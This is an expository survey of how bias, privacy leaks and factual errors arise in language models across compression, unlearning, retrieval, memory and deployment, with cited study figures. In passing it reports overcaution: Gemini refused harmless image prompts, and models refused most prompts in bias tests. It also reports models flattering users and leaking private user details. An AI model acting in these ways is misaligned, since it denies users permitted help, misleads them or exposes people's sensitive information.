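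Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning also depends on how the student is trained. They used LoRA with different ranks, which set how many parameters are added to the model. When a Qwen2.5 teacher had a preference for wolves, the student's answers mentioned wolves 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The effect vanished with full fine-tuning. It also mostly vanished when Qwen's default instructions, which had been used in training, were removed from the prompt, with the rank-32 student then mentioning wolves only 12.9% of the time.

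The title somewhat overstates the evidence, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method isn't public. A love of wolves is also very different from a social bias. Still, the results mean that developers can't rule out an inherited bias just by removing stereotypes from the teacher's text. They have to test the student with the same standing instructions used in its training.

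### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse scale. For a group of weights w stored with N bits each, Zhang and colleagues use the rule

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, then Δ is 0.1 at four bits, and a weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If unlearning had changed this weight from 0.32 to 0.33, it would still round to 0.3, so compression would undo the change. At eight bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct, at about 0.319 and 0.331.

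Compressing a model after unlearning can bring back a large part of the forgotten material. Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Methods that also protected the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits. Protecting other abilities keeps the changes to the weights small, so rounding the weights during compression is more likely to erase those changes.

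*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured weight changes 47 to 828 times smaller than a four-bit step. A change that small can still matter if it moves a weight across a rounding boundary, say from 0.349 to 0.351, but if the weights are spread evenly, this happens to only about one in 47 to one in 828 of them. The knowledge that returned raised scores on the paper's multiple-choice tests by at most about seven percentage points, far less than in the earlier study, so the size of the problem depends on the method and the test.

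Newer methods can better prevent forgotten content from returning when a model is quantized. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at four or eight bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for reciting forgotten books stayed below 1 at four bits, but the score for news rose by 4.7 points to 5.8. In both cases, the developers tested their own method.

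### What average scores hide

Compression can change many of a model's answers without changing its overall bias score, because answers that become biased can offset others that become unbiased. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions on 13 bias tests. Where the overall score had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of answers still switched between biased and unbiased on two multiple-choice tests. The figure was 21% on a test of longer conversations, but that test relied on an automatic judge that proved unreliable on some similar tests.

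Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, which makes sense because a small disturbance can reverse a close choice. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The number of bits mattered more. About 2% of overall bias scores changed significantly at eight bits, compared with 9% to 13% at four.

The changes can also favor one group over another. In compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people became 10.3% less common on one test, while biased answers about men became 7% more common. The extremes that Hua and colleagues report, −14.1% and +18.6%, come from two different models, although their paper describes them as occurring within the same model. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) tries to limit such changes by adding a constraint on stereotypes to the rounding procedure.

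The same problem is clearer across languages. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found that compressing small models to three bits worsened text prediction two to four times as much in other languages as in English. A small correction for each language recovered 70% to 83% of this loss for languages with non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the loss in accuracy on a knowledge test.

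On another knowledge test, *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that English scores fell by at most 5.4%, while one small Qwen model scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba, where guessing would get 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, so it doesn't measure lost knowledge alone. An average across languages would hide much of this difference if most of the questions were in English. If 95% of the questions are in English and accuracy on them falls by 1 point, the average falls by less than 2 points even if accuracy on the rest falls by 20.

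Compression doesn't always cause such losses. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) found that several older models largely kept their accuracy in Arabic, English and Indic languages when compressed to four and eight bits. Many compression methods use sample text to decide how to round. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B predicted text best, on average across ten languages, when the samples were in several languages.

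There is less evidence on how compression affects confidence. In 2024 Irina Proskurina and colleagues found that four-bit compression lowered the probability that models assigned to correct answers, especially where the original model was unsure. Hua and colleagues found that the overall spread of uncertainty hardly changed. Calibration could still have worsened, because a model that is as confident as before but right less often has become overconfident.

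### Tests to repeat after each change

Developers should test the exact version they plan to release, at its final numerical precision and with its system prompt. Each change also requires specific tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | Ask about the forgotten person by name, in reworded questions and with pictures. Check whether brief fine-tuning restores the facts, whether the model invents replacements, and whether it still knows about similar people. |
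| Distillation | Try to extract both the student's and the teacher's training data. Run the bias and factual tests on the student itself. |
| Quantization | Repeat all the unlearning tests. Compare answers one by one with the original model's, and report bias, accuracy and calibration separately for each group and language. |
| Later fine-tuning | Repeat the unlearning tests, even if the new data is harmless and unrelated. |

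The unlearning tests work best when the model can be compared with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. A developer who can't afford to retrain the full model can add invented people to a fine-tuning set, train one copy on the whole set and a second without some of those people, and check whether unlearning them makes the first copy match the second. This tests the method, but it doesn't show that any real person's data has been removed. Real data may be harder to remove if it appears on many pages.

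## Deployment: prompts, documents, memory and output checks

A model that passed every test before release can still fail inside a product. Its weights usually stay fixed between releases, but the hidden instructions, uploaded files, retrieved documents and stored memories it receives can change with each request.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes asks her company's AI assistant to answer a conference organizer's email about her hotel room. She attaches the conference program and wants the reply to follow the company's travel policy.

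The product starts the prompt with hidden instructions, such as "personalize every reply", which is harmless in a private chat but risky in a message to a stranger. A converter turns the attached PDF into text, but may produce nothing if the PDF is a scan. A search tool may return last year's version of the travel policy. The product also adds memories of earlier conversations, including one about insulin. The model's replies are partly random, so the same request can produce a discreet reply once and a revealing one later. A filter checks the draft, but may miss a problem or block a harmless message. Finally, the product saves the exchange in a log, which may keep her medical details longer than she expects.

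Some failures at this stage don't involve the model, so better training can't prevent them. In March 2023, a bug in a software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

### Errors in retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a model documents to answer from, so it depends less on what its weights store. A RAG system cuts a document collection into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers. It converts the question the same way, then puts the passages with the most similar lists into the prompt.

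The search can miss the right document, or find it without the text reaching the model. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), a study of an agent that searches the web, gives an example of the second problem in a question whose answer was Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque in India. The agent's search results listed three of the four relevant pages, but it opened only parts of a page about the world's largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". A product can also retrieve the right passage and then cut it to save space, which *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls a packing failure. Even when a model has the right text, it can draw a conclusion the text doesn't support.

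*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) counted how often models answered science questions wrongly even though the search had found the correct evidence.

| Model | Wrong answers | Evidence found | Evidence not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 227 | 163 (71.8%) | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 210 | 188 (89.5%) | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 185 | 175 (94.6%) | 10 |
| Mistral Large | 293 | 280 (95.6%) | 13 |

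GPT-5 made only 12 fewer errors than Gemini in using evidence. Its percentage of these errors is much lower mainly because it failed to find the evidence more often.

Other studies divide the errors differently. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) manually checked errors where the search had found the evidence and attributed 64.5% of them to the steps after the passages were ranked. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) combined more than 150 papers on academic and industrial systems and attributed 40.9% of failures to retrieval, 30.9% to generation and the rest to the stages between them. Search probably accounts for more failures in real products than in many tests, because users also ask about things no document in the collection covers.

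A model can also rely on its memory instead of the retrieved documents. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller ones. They had three older models answer each one from the retrieved passages alone, from memory alone, and from both. They classed the evidence as missing in 7.0% of cases, off target in 7.5% and "overridden" by memory in 28.4%, and concluded that hallucination depends more on how models use evidence than on retrieval.

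The 28.4% figure only weakly supports that conclusion. A case counts as overridden if the model fails when restricted to the passages but succeeds when allowed to use its memory, so the model can override the evidence and be right. In one of the study's examples, about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without documents and wrongly answered "Bosnian" with them.

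Adding more passages doesn't reliably help, since the model then has more irrelevant text to ignore. Developers should log which passages the search returned and which reached the model, because otherwise they may spend time improving a search engine that already finds the right page.

### Files that fail to load

Products can lose all or part of a file without notifying the user or the model. An image upload may time out, or a converter may extract no text from a scanned letter. If the product keeps only the first 200 pages of a 300-page contract, a model asked about the termination clause on page 250 may answer that there isn't one, which is false but consistent with the text it received.

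Models often describe images they never received, so developers shouldn't rely on the model to report that one is missing. Ordinary software can check a file before the model runs. If text extraction from a 40-page PDF yields only 200 characters, it has almost certainly failed, and an image whose pixels are all the same color is blank. The product can then ask the user for a new copy or tell the model which pages are missing. These checks take very little computation, but they can't detect a readable X-ray that belongs to the wrong patient.

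### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to reduce a model's reliance on expectation while it writes, without retraining. In the version for images that Sicong Leng and colleagues published in 2023, the model processes each request twice, once with the real image v and once with a copy v′ covered in heavy noise. What the model predicts from the noisy copy comes mostly from the question and its general expectations. The method scores each possible next token y by

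(1 + α) · log p(y | v, q) − α · log p(y | v′, q),

where q is the question, and converts the scores back into probabilities. A larger α subtracts more of the expectation.

For example, when asked whether an image of a kitchen without a refrigerator contains one, a model might answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. With the noisy copy of the image, it answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%. If α = 1, the new weights are 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for "yes" and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "no". After normalization, the probability of "no" rises from 40% to 80%.

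The subtraction can also promote nonsense. A stray word with a probability of 0.1% for the real image and 0.0001% for the noisy one would get a weight of 1, more than "yes". The method therefore considers only tokens that satisfy

p(y | v, q) ≥ β · (probability of the most likely token),

with β typically set to 0.1.

On POPE's adversarial questions, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 80.9%. Recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, but precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%, so a larger share of the model's "yes" answers claimed objects that weren't in the image. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), Hao Yin and colleagues argued that much of the improvement from such methods on POPE comes from shifting answers toward "yes" and from the cutoff, which makes sampling less random. The method also roughly doubles the computation per token. Always choosing the most likely token is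 a useful baseline for comparison because it needs no extra computation.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A product can also withhold an answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. The confidence can be a number the model outputs or the share of sampled answers that agree. Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

Suppose users ask a model 1,000 questions, and its confidence scores match how often its answers are correct. The scores are 95% for 600 answers, 60% for 250 and 20% for 150.

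| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| 50% | 720 | 130 | 150 |
| 90% | 570 | 30 | 400 |

The 50% confidence threshold blocks 120 wrong answers and 30 right ones. Raising it to 90% blocks another 100 wrong answers but also another 150 right ones, which might suit a hospital but not a trivia app. If the model assigned 95% confidence to every answer, neither threshold would block any errors, so developers have to check calibration on their own users' questions first. They can do this without access to the weights, whereas training a model to abstain requires changing them.

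Some products use a cruder rule and tell the model to answer only from the retrieved documents. On factual questions in the medical tests by Elchafei and colleagues, this reduced the overlap between Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers and the reference answers from 0.376 to 0.222, where 1 is a perfect match. Without any documents, the model scored 0.337. The measure gives a refusal the same zero as a completely wrong answer, so it measures the harm the rule does but not the errors it prevents. Some refusals have no benefit. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined failures by small models that had received a passage containing the answer, and 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures were refusals or hedges.

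### Information in the wrong setting

A model can leak training data from its weights and context from its prompt, and the two kinds of leak need different defenses. A model trained with perfect differential privacy could still repeat a diagnosis that the product had just added to its prompt, and unlearning can't remove a memory stored in a separate database.

Most research on context leaks uses contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, which cover who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it and on what terms. A patient may tell her doctor her diagnosis, and the doctor may pass it to a specialist, but her AI assistant should not give it to a hotel. A list of private facts can't capture this, because the same fact can be necessary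 in one message and inappropriate in another.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts and 45 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. GPT-5 labeled which facts each task needed and which were inappropriate to share, from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels all three viewpoints agreed on. They measured violations as the share of a person's facts that a model revealed inappropriately at least once across five attempts at every task.

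| Model | Facts revealed inappropriately | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out the most information its tasks required. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it supplied the labels.

Leaks accumulate with use. If a fact has a probability p of leaking in each message, the probability that it leaks at least once in n messages is

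1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

so a 1% risk per message becomes 33% after 40 messages. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% with five attempts. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, five attempts would have given about 40%. Some facts evidently leak again and again while others rarely do, so developers could start by finding the ones that leak most.

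GPT-5 often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of those it didn't need. Telling models to protect privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

Newer models follow such instructions better, at least on the surface. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a recipient could guess a secret that the assistant never named. The researchers gave five current models memories of an invented user, including records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, a religion or money problems. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, meals and travel that could be answered without using the trait. Another model read each reply and guessed the user's private traits. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed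 the trait. The researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memory held no sensitive records, so the table shows only what those records added.

| Model | Named | Guessed | Named, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
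| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

These figures count only the guesser's first choice. With three guesses, the rates for the first three models under the privacy instruction rise to between 16% and 25%. The instruction hardly affected how well the models completed the tasks. Without the instruction, more reasoning reduced the rate at which GPT-6.1 Sol named a trait from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the guesser's success rate fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

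The contrast between naming and hinting depends partly on the word lists. A reply counted as naming Judaism only if it contained "Jewish", "Judaism" or "Jew", so a request for a kosher meal and time for Torah study counted as a hint. A mention of carrying insulin on a plane also counted as a hint. A product whose filter searches for such words would miss the same replies. However, the guesser was told to look for private traits, which a busy hotel clerk might never think about.

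Deleting the word "diabetes" from the assistant's memory wouldn't help much. When Huang and colleagues removed trait names from the records but kept details such as medical supplies, the guesser did almost as well (20.6% instead of 21.0%, with the privacy instruction). They suggest, but didn't test, giving the model only the memories a task needs, having a second model rewrite the reply, or asking the user before sending anything revealing. The assistant could also ask whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why.

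Agents that use tools can access more private material. AI Accelerator Institute's *Is your most capable AI agent also your biggest data leak* reports that seven models tested on workplace tasks violated privacy in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Agents that completed more of their tasks also tended to violate privacy more. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful may also lead it to reveal stored details without being asked, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

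### What photographs reveal

A photograph can reveal information that its owner never wrote down, such as where it was taken, because each visible clue reduces the number of possible places. For example, the street in a photograph might be in any of 1,000 towns. If one town in 20 has the type of trash can shown, one in 10 has the type of tree and one in 5 has the shop, the three clues together leave about one town, provided they are independent.

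Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues tested such inferences in 2024 with ordinary online photographs that didn't show their owners. The best model inferred the owners' personal traits with 77.6% accuracy, and accuracy rose with model capability. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Weidi Luo and colleagues tested 11 models on 500 photographs, including selfies taken in private settings. The models were consistently better than people without special expertise at identifying where the photographs were taken.

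None of this requires the model to have memorized anything about the person. Removing the location tag from an image file doesn't prevent it, since the clues are in the picture. A product could refuse to locate any photograph, but then it couldn't help someone identify a mountain in an old family album. Refusing only for photographs of homes and private individuals is more useful, though the product has to recognize those cases reliably.

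### Rewritten prompts and Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 Google's Gemini app produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people while it worked on a fix. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

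In its explanation, Google didn't say how the tuning worked. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that the chatbot rewrote users' prompts to add diversity before it generated the images. If so, a request for "a German soldier in 1943" could reach the image generator with an added instruction to vary ethnicity, and the generator would follow it. The correction for bias would then have caused a factual error without any change to the image generator's weights.

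*Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) examined such rewriting in a rival product, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, where the researchers could read the rewritten prompts. The request "a group of rich people" became a long description that began with "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some diversity. The request "rich people" got no such addition, and its images showed little diversity.

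All 20 images generated for "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man in business clothes. One rewritten prompt, given as an example, mentioned a tailored suit and a modern office, and none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. So the rewriting step added the suit and the office, and the image generator added the young white man. A user who sees only the request and the picture can't tell which step introduced which bias.

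Developers don't always see the rewritten text either. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* states that rewriting is on by default for several versions of its Imagen 3 and 4 generators. The service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. Turning the feature off may lower image quality. A better compromise would be to always return the rewritten prompt, and to avoid adding or changing ethnicity when the user has specified a person, a period or a place.

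### Bias that refusals hide

Refusals can make a biased model look fair, because many bias tests rely on questions that the model won't answer. In a typical test, the model is given a photograph and asked whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried four such tests. GPT-5 refused or gave an unusable answer to between 49% and 97% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to between 81% and 100%.

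Their alternative, published in August 2026, attaches a photograph as if it showed the user, then gives the model an unrelated task: writing a story about an imaginary person, explaining a technical term or answering an exam question. None of the models refused. A face reveals nothing about what someone knows, so an unbiased model should write about the same occupations and explain terms at the same level whoever is in the picture.

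For each occupation or other item, the researchers computed the share P(a) that belongs to each group a in the set of groups A, and compared it with an equal split:

score = 100 · [½ Σ |P(a) − 1/|A||] / (1 − 1/|A|).

With two groups, a score of 14.5 means a split of about 57 to 43, and a score of 48 means a split of about 74 to 26. The table gives results for five of the 20 models.

| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Exams, gender |
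|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o wrote about mechanics for men and nurses for women. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to explain physics in more technical language to white users than to other users. Bias on one task hardly predicted bias on another, as InternVL's results show. Commercial models had lower average scores than open ones, especially for stories.

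The measure counts deviations in either direction, so chance alone keeps scores above zero, especially for occupations that appear in only a few stories. The smallest scores in the table may reflect little or no bias. GPT-5's exam score of 0.5 is a relative difference in accuracy of about 1%. The story results are much harder to dismiss, though all the commercial models in the study are now old. The method also measures only outputs, so it could miss associations like those in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which became visible only when the researchers replaced a model's internal states.

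### Users and inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift means that the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from those it trained on. For example, OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP reports that the model could recognize thousands of kinds of objects in photographs but correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test. A simple classifier that used the raw pixels did better. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled the digits.

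A change in who uses a product can have the same effect. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a tenth of a product's users are Black and the rest are white, these rates give an average error of 20.6%. If half are Black, the average rises to 27%, even though the error rate for each group is unchanged. The researchers traced the gap to the systems' processing of sound and recommended more varied training recordings.

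Retrieval can help when the new users need facts the model lacks, and Yang and colleagues include it among the ways to adapt a model to a new domain. But it can't help when the system has misrecognized a spoken question. A threshold for abstaining may also disadvantage some speakers, because the system will refuse to answer them more often if it assigns lower confidence to their speech. If its confidence is wrongly high, it will give them more incorrect answers instead.

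### Monitoring after release

Developers can monitor a product by counting refusals, failed uploads and empty searches, and by rerunning a fixed set of test questions after each change. They can also collect complaints and have people review a random sample of conversations. These methods work well for frequent or sudden failures. If a new file converter breaks, the number of characters extracted per page drops the same day. If a product expands into a new country, the mix of languages in its requests changes before anyone complains.

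Rare failures are harder to find. If reviewers check n random conversations and find no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about

3/n,

with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 1,000 therefore allows a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

Automatic checks miss many errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports detection rates of 8.3% for questions that the document collection doesn't cover, 5.9% for answers in which memory overrides a document, and 22.8% for faulty reasoning from the right documents. These figures are rough and pool very different systems, but low rates make sense because a fluent answer from memory looks much like one from a document unless the check compares it with the documents.

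Users can only report errors they notice. Someone who believes a false answer won't complain, and the woman with diabetes may never learn what the organizer guessed. Users can also rate a failure highly, as they may have done when GPT-4o began to flatter people. Bias is nearly invisible in a single conversation, because a woman who gets a simple explanation of entropy doesn't see the technical one that a man would have received. To find it, developers have to compare the responses to requests that differ only in the apparent user, which Hirota and colleagues recommend doing both before and after release. They also suggest that continuous monitoring may explain why commercial models were less biased than open ones, but the models also differ in their training.

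Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. Reviewers can trace a leak only if the log contains the memories and documents the model received, so the log becomes another copy of the most sensitive material in the system. Developers can reduce this risk by restricting access to the log, deleting full records after a few weeks and keeping only counts for longer. However, deleting records sooner means they can investigate fewer old failures when complaints arrive.

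## Early repairs compared with late ones, and who can make them

Deleting a phone number from a text file takes almost no computing power. Once a model has learned the number, the only sure way to remove it is to train the model again without it. Pretraining alone took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3. An early repair also benefits every model later built on the same data, but it requires someone to recognize the problem before training.

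Filtering pretraining data is a realistic way to remove phone numbers, which have a recognizable form. It is much harder to filter out a stereotype spread across millions of mostly harmless sentences. Filtering cannot prevent a model from generating a false birthday when the data never mentions the real one, so developers have to train the model later to abstain. Late repairs are also easier to reverse. A developer who sets a confidence threshold too high can lower it the same day, but one who filters out too much text has to pretrain again.

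### Bias before and after training

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence about when bias forms is good. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, stereotype scores rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, and changed little in later stages. But they tested no debiasing method, and bias that forms early in training may not be easiest to remove at that point.

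One comparison of data filters gives little help to a developer who wants to reduce stereotyping by filtering training data. The filter kept the 10% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest. On a test where 50% is neutral, filtering one web collection raised the model's stereotype score by 3.70 points, and filtering another lowered it by 1.85. Ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed spanned 3.94 points on the same test, so chance may explain much of both changes. On stereotypes about physical appearance, the ten models spanned more than 19 points.

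Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, came closer to a direct comparison of stages. They used small models trained on 100 million words as stand-ins for BERT, an early Google language model, which cut a pretraining run from more than 500 hours on a graphics processor to about 30.

The researchers tried one repair, counterfactual data augmentation, at two stages. This method adds a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that mentions a gender, such as "she is a surgeon" for "he is a surgeon". Applying it before pretraining enlarged the text collection by about 59%. The model learned more slowly at first but almost caught up, and its bias did not keep growing as the original model's had. Adding the same number of random duplicates hurt performance equally but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction came from balancing the genders. When the researchers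 instead trained finished models further on balanced Wikipedia text, bias also fell, but performance dropped somewhat.

The repair therefore worked at both stages. The experiment can't show at which stage it works better, because the two versions used different texts and the researchers measured bias without first fine-tuning the models for a new task. Another late method, a loss designed to neutralize stereotypes, reduced bias more than the other fine-tuning methods but also lowered accuracy the most. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* reports that training a finished model to forget stereotyped statements and retain opposite ones reduced bias without reversing its direction or harming general abilities.

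To settle whether early repairs work better than late ones, researchers could pretrain one large model on rebalanced data, repair an otherwise identical model after pretraining, fine-tune both for the same job and compare them. Even if the early repair clearly worked better, its advantage might not last. In experiments by Steed and colleagues, fine-tuning on labeled biographies recreated occupational bias in a classifier built on a pretrained model that had been made less biased.

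### Personal data that a model never learned

The evidence is better for personal data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared four defenses against the same leak. They fine-tuned small models, mainly a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on financial documents and German hospital records. The tasks, such as planning a patient's follow-up care, didn't require names, but the records contained them. To test for leaks, they gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and let it continue.

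Two defenses acted during fine-tuning: differential privacy, with ε between 2 and 8, and a penalty for learning names. The other two acted afterwards: unlearning, and preference training that favored text with the names masked.

On 26,306 hospital discharge summaries, private training cut one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the largest reduction of any method. But its results were unstable from run to run. When the researchers sampled 32 continuations for each prompt, the two late methods leaked considerably less. They were also more stable and used fewer resources. Adding preference training to private training did not combine the strengths of both.

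The late methods may have hidden names without removing them. None of the names used for unlearning were in the test, so the success of unlearning suggests that the model learned to avoid names in general. The late methods also depend on a good list of examples, whereas private training needs no list.

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much personal information remains in a model after unlearning hides it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and Enron emails, then applied 19 unlearning methods. They also trained a comparison model on the news articles alone. After brief further training on similar records, the comparison model gave 13% of the personal details correctly, presumably because work addresses follow patterns. With 17 of the 19 methods, the unlearned model gave more than half correctly, close to the 61% from a model that had unlearned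 nothing.

Of the two exceptions, one held recovery to about 18% but lowered the model's score for answering questions about the news from 27 to 8. The other, which replaced the correct details with wrong ones, made the model reveal about twice as many correct details as before when asked directly. Leaving the emails out of training was far more durable than nearly every method of making the model forget them.

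Private training makes some deletion requests easier to meet. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain records. The paper notes that a privately trained model already does this approximately for a single record, so the developer has nothing more to do. The guarantee weakens for larger deletions, as it does for repeated documents. It also does not cover what the paper calls unlearning, the removal of a whole behavior and the knowledge behind it, which would still require substantial changes to the model.

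*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) sets a stricter standard: no efficient test may distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. It concludes that private training strong enough to meet this standard would make the model useless. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that private training also has to happen from the start, so it can't repair a model already in use.

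A compromise is to prepare for deletion requests before they arrive. In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), the developer first trains a model on data protected by a formal privacy guarantee and keeps a copy. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the original data to make it more useful and gives customers that version. When someone asks for deletion, the developer can fine-tune the protected copy on the remaining data, which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. Until then, the model in use lacks the formal privacy guarantee.

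Developers can also choose when in pretraining a model encounters personal data. *Hubble* (2025) inserted sensitive text at different points in pretraining and found that models can forget it if they don't keep encountering it. The paper recommends placing such text early and diluting it in a larger training corpus.

However, later data can undo this benefit. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied 177 email addresses that became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. When the researchers removed later text that shared names with these addresses and repeated that part of training, only 10 were still extractable. If a filter can recognize a detail, removing it before training is therefore safer than relying on the model to forget it.

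### How long early repairs last

The most direct evidence on how durable repairs are comes from research on other harms. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted relearning the material through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, much longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering doesn't replace protections at deployment.

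Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later work in which this eliminated the unwanted ability with less damage to useful ones, and the method worked better in larger models.

Removing harmful text doesn't necessarily teach a model to behave well. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built on Safety Pretraining, an earlier project that rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and added examples of refusals. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the rewrites and refusals from the start, others only after 20% or 60% of training, and another trained on safe text alone.

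With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely of the base models to continue harmful requests. The models that received the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the 20% model did best. Average scores on general tests stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%. Models that started earlier also received more safety material, so timing wasn't the only difference between them, but more material didn't consistently make models safer.

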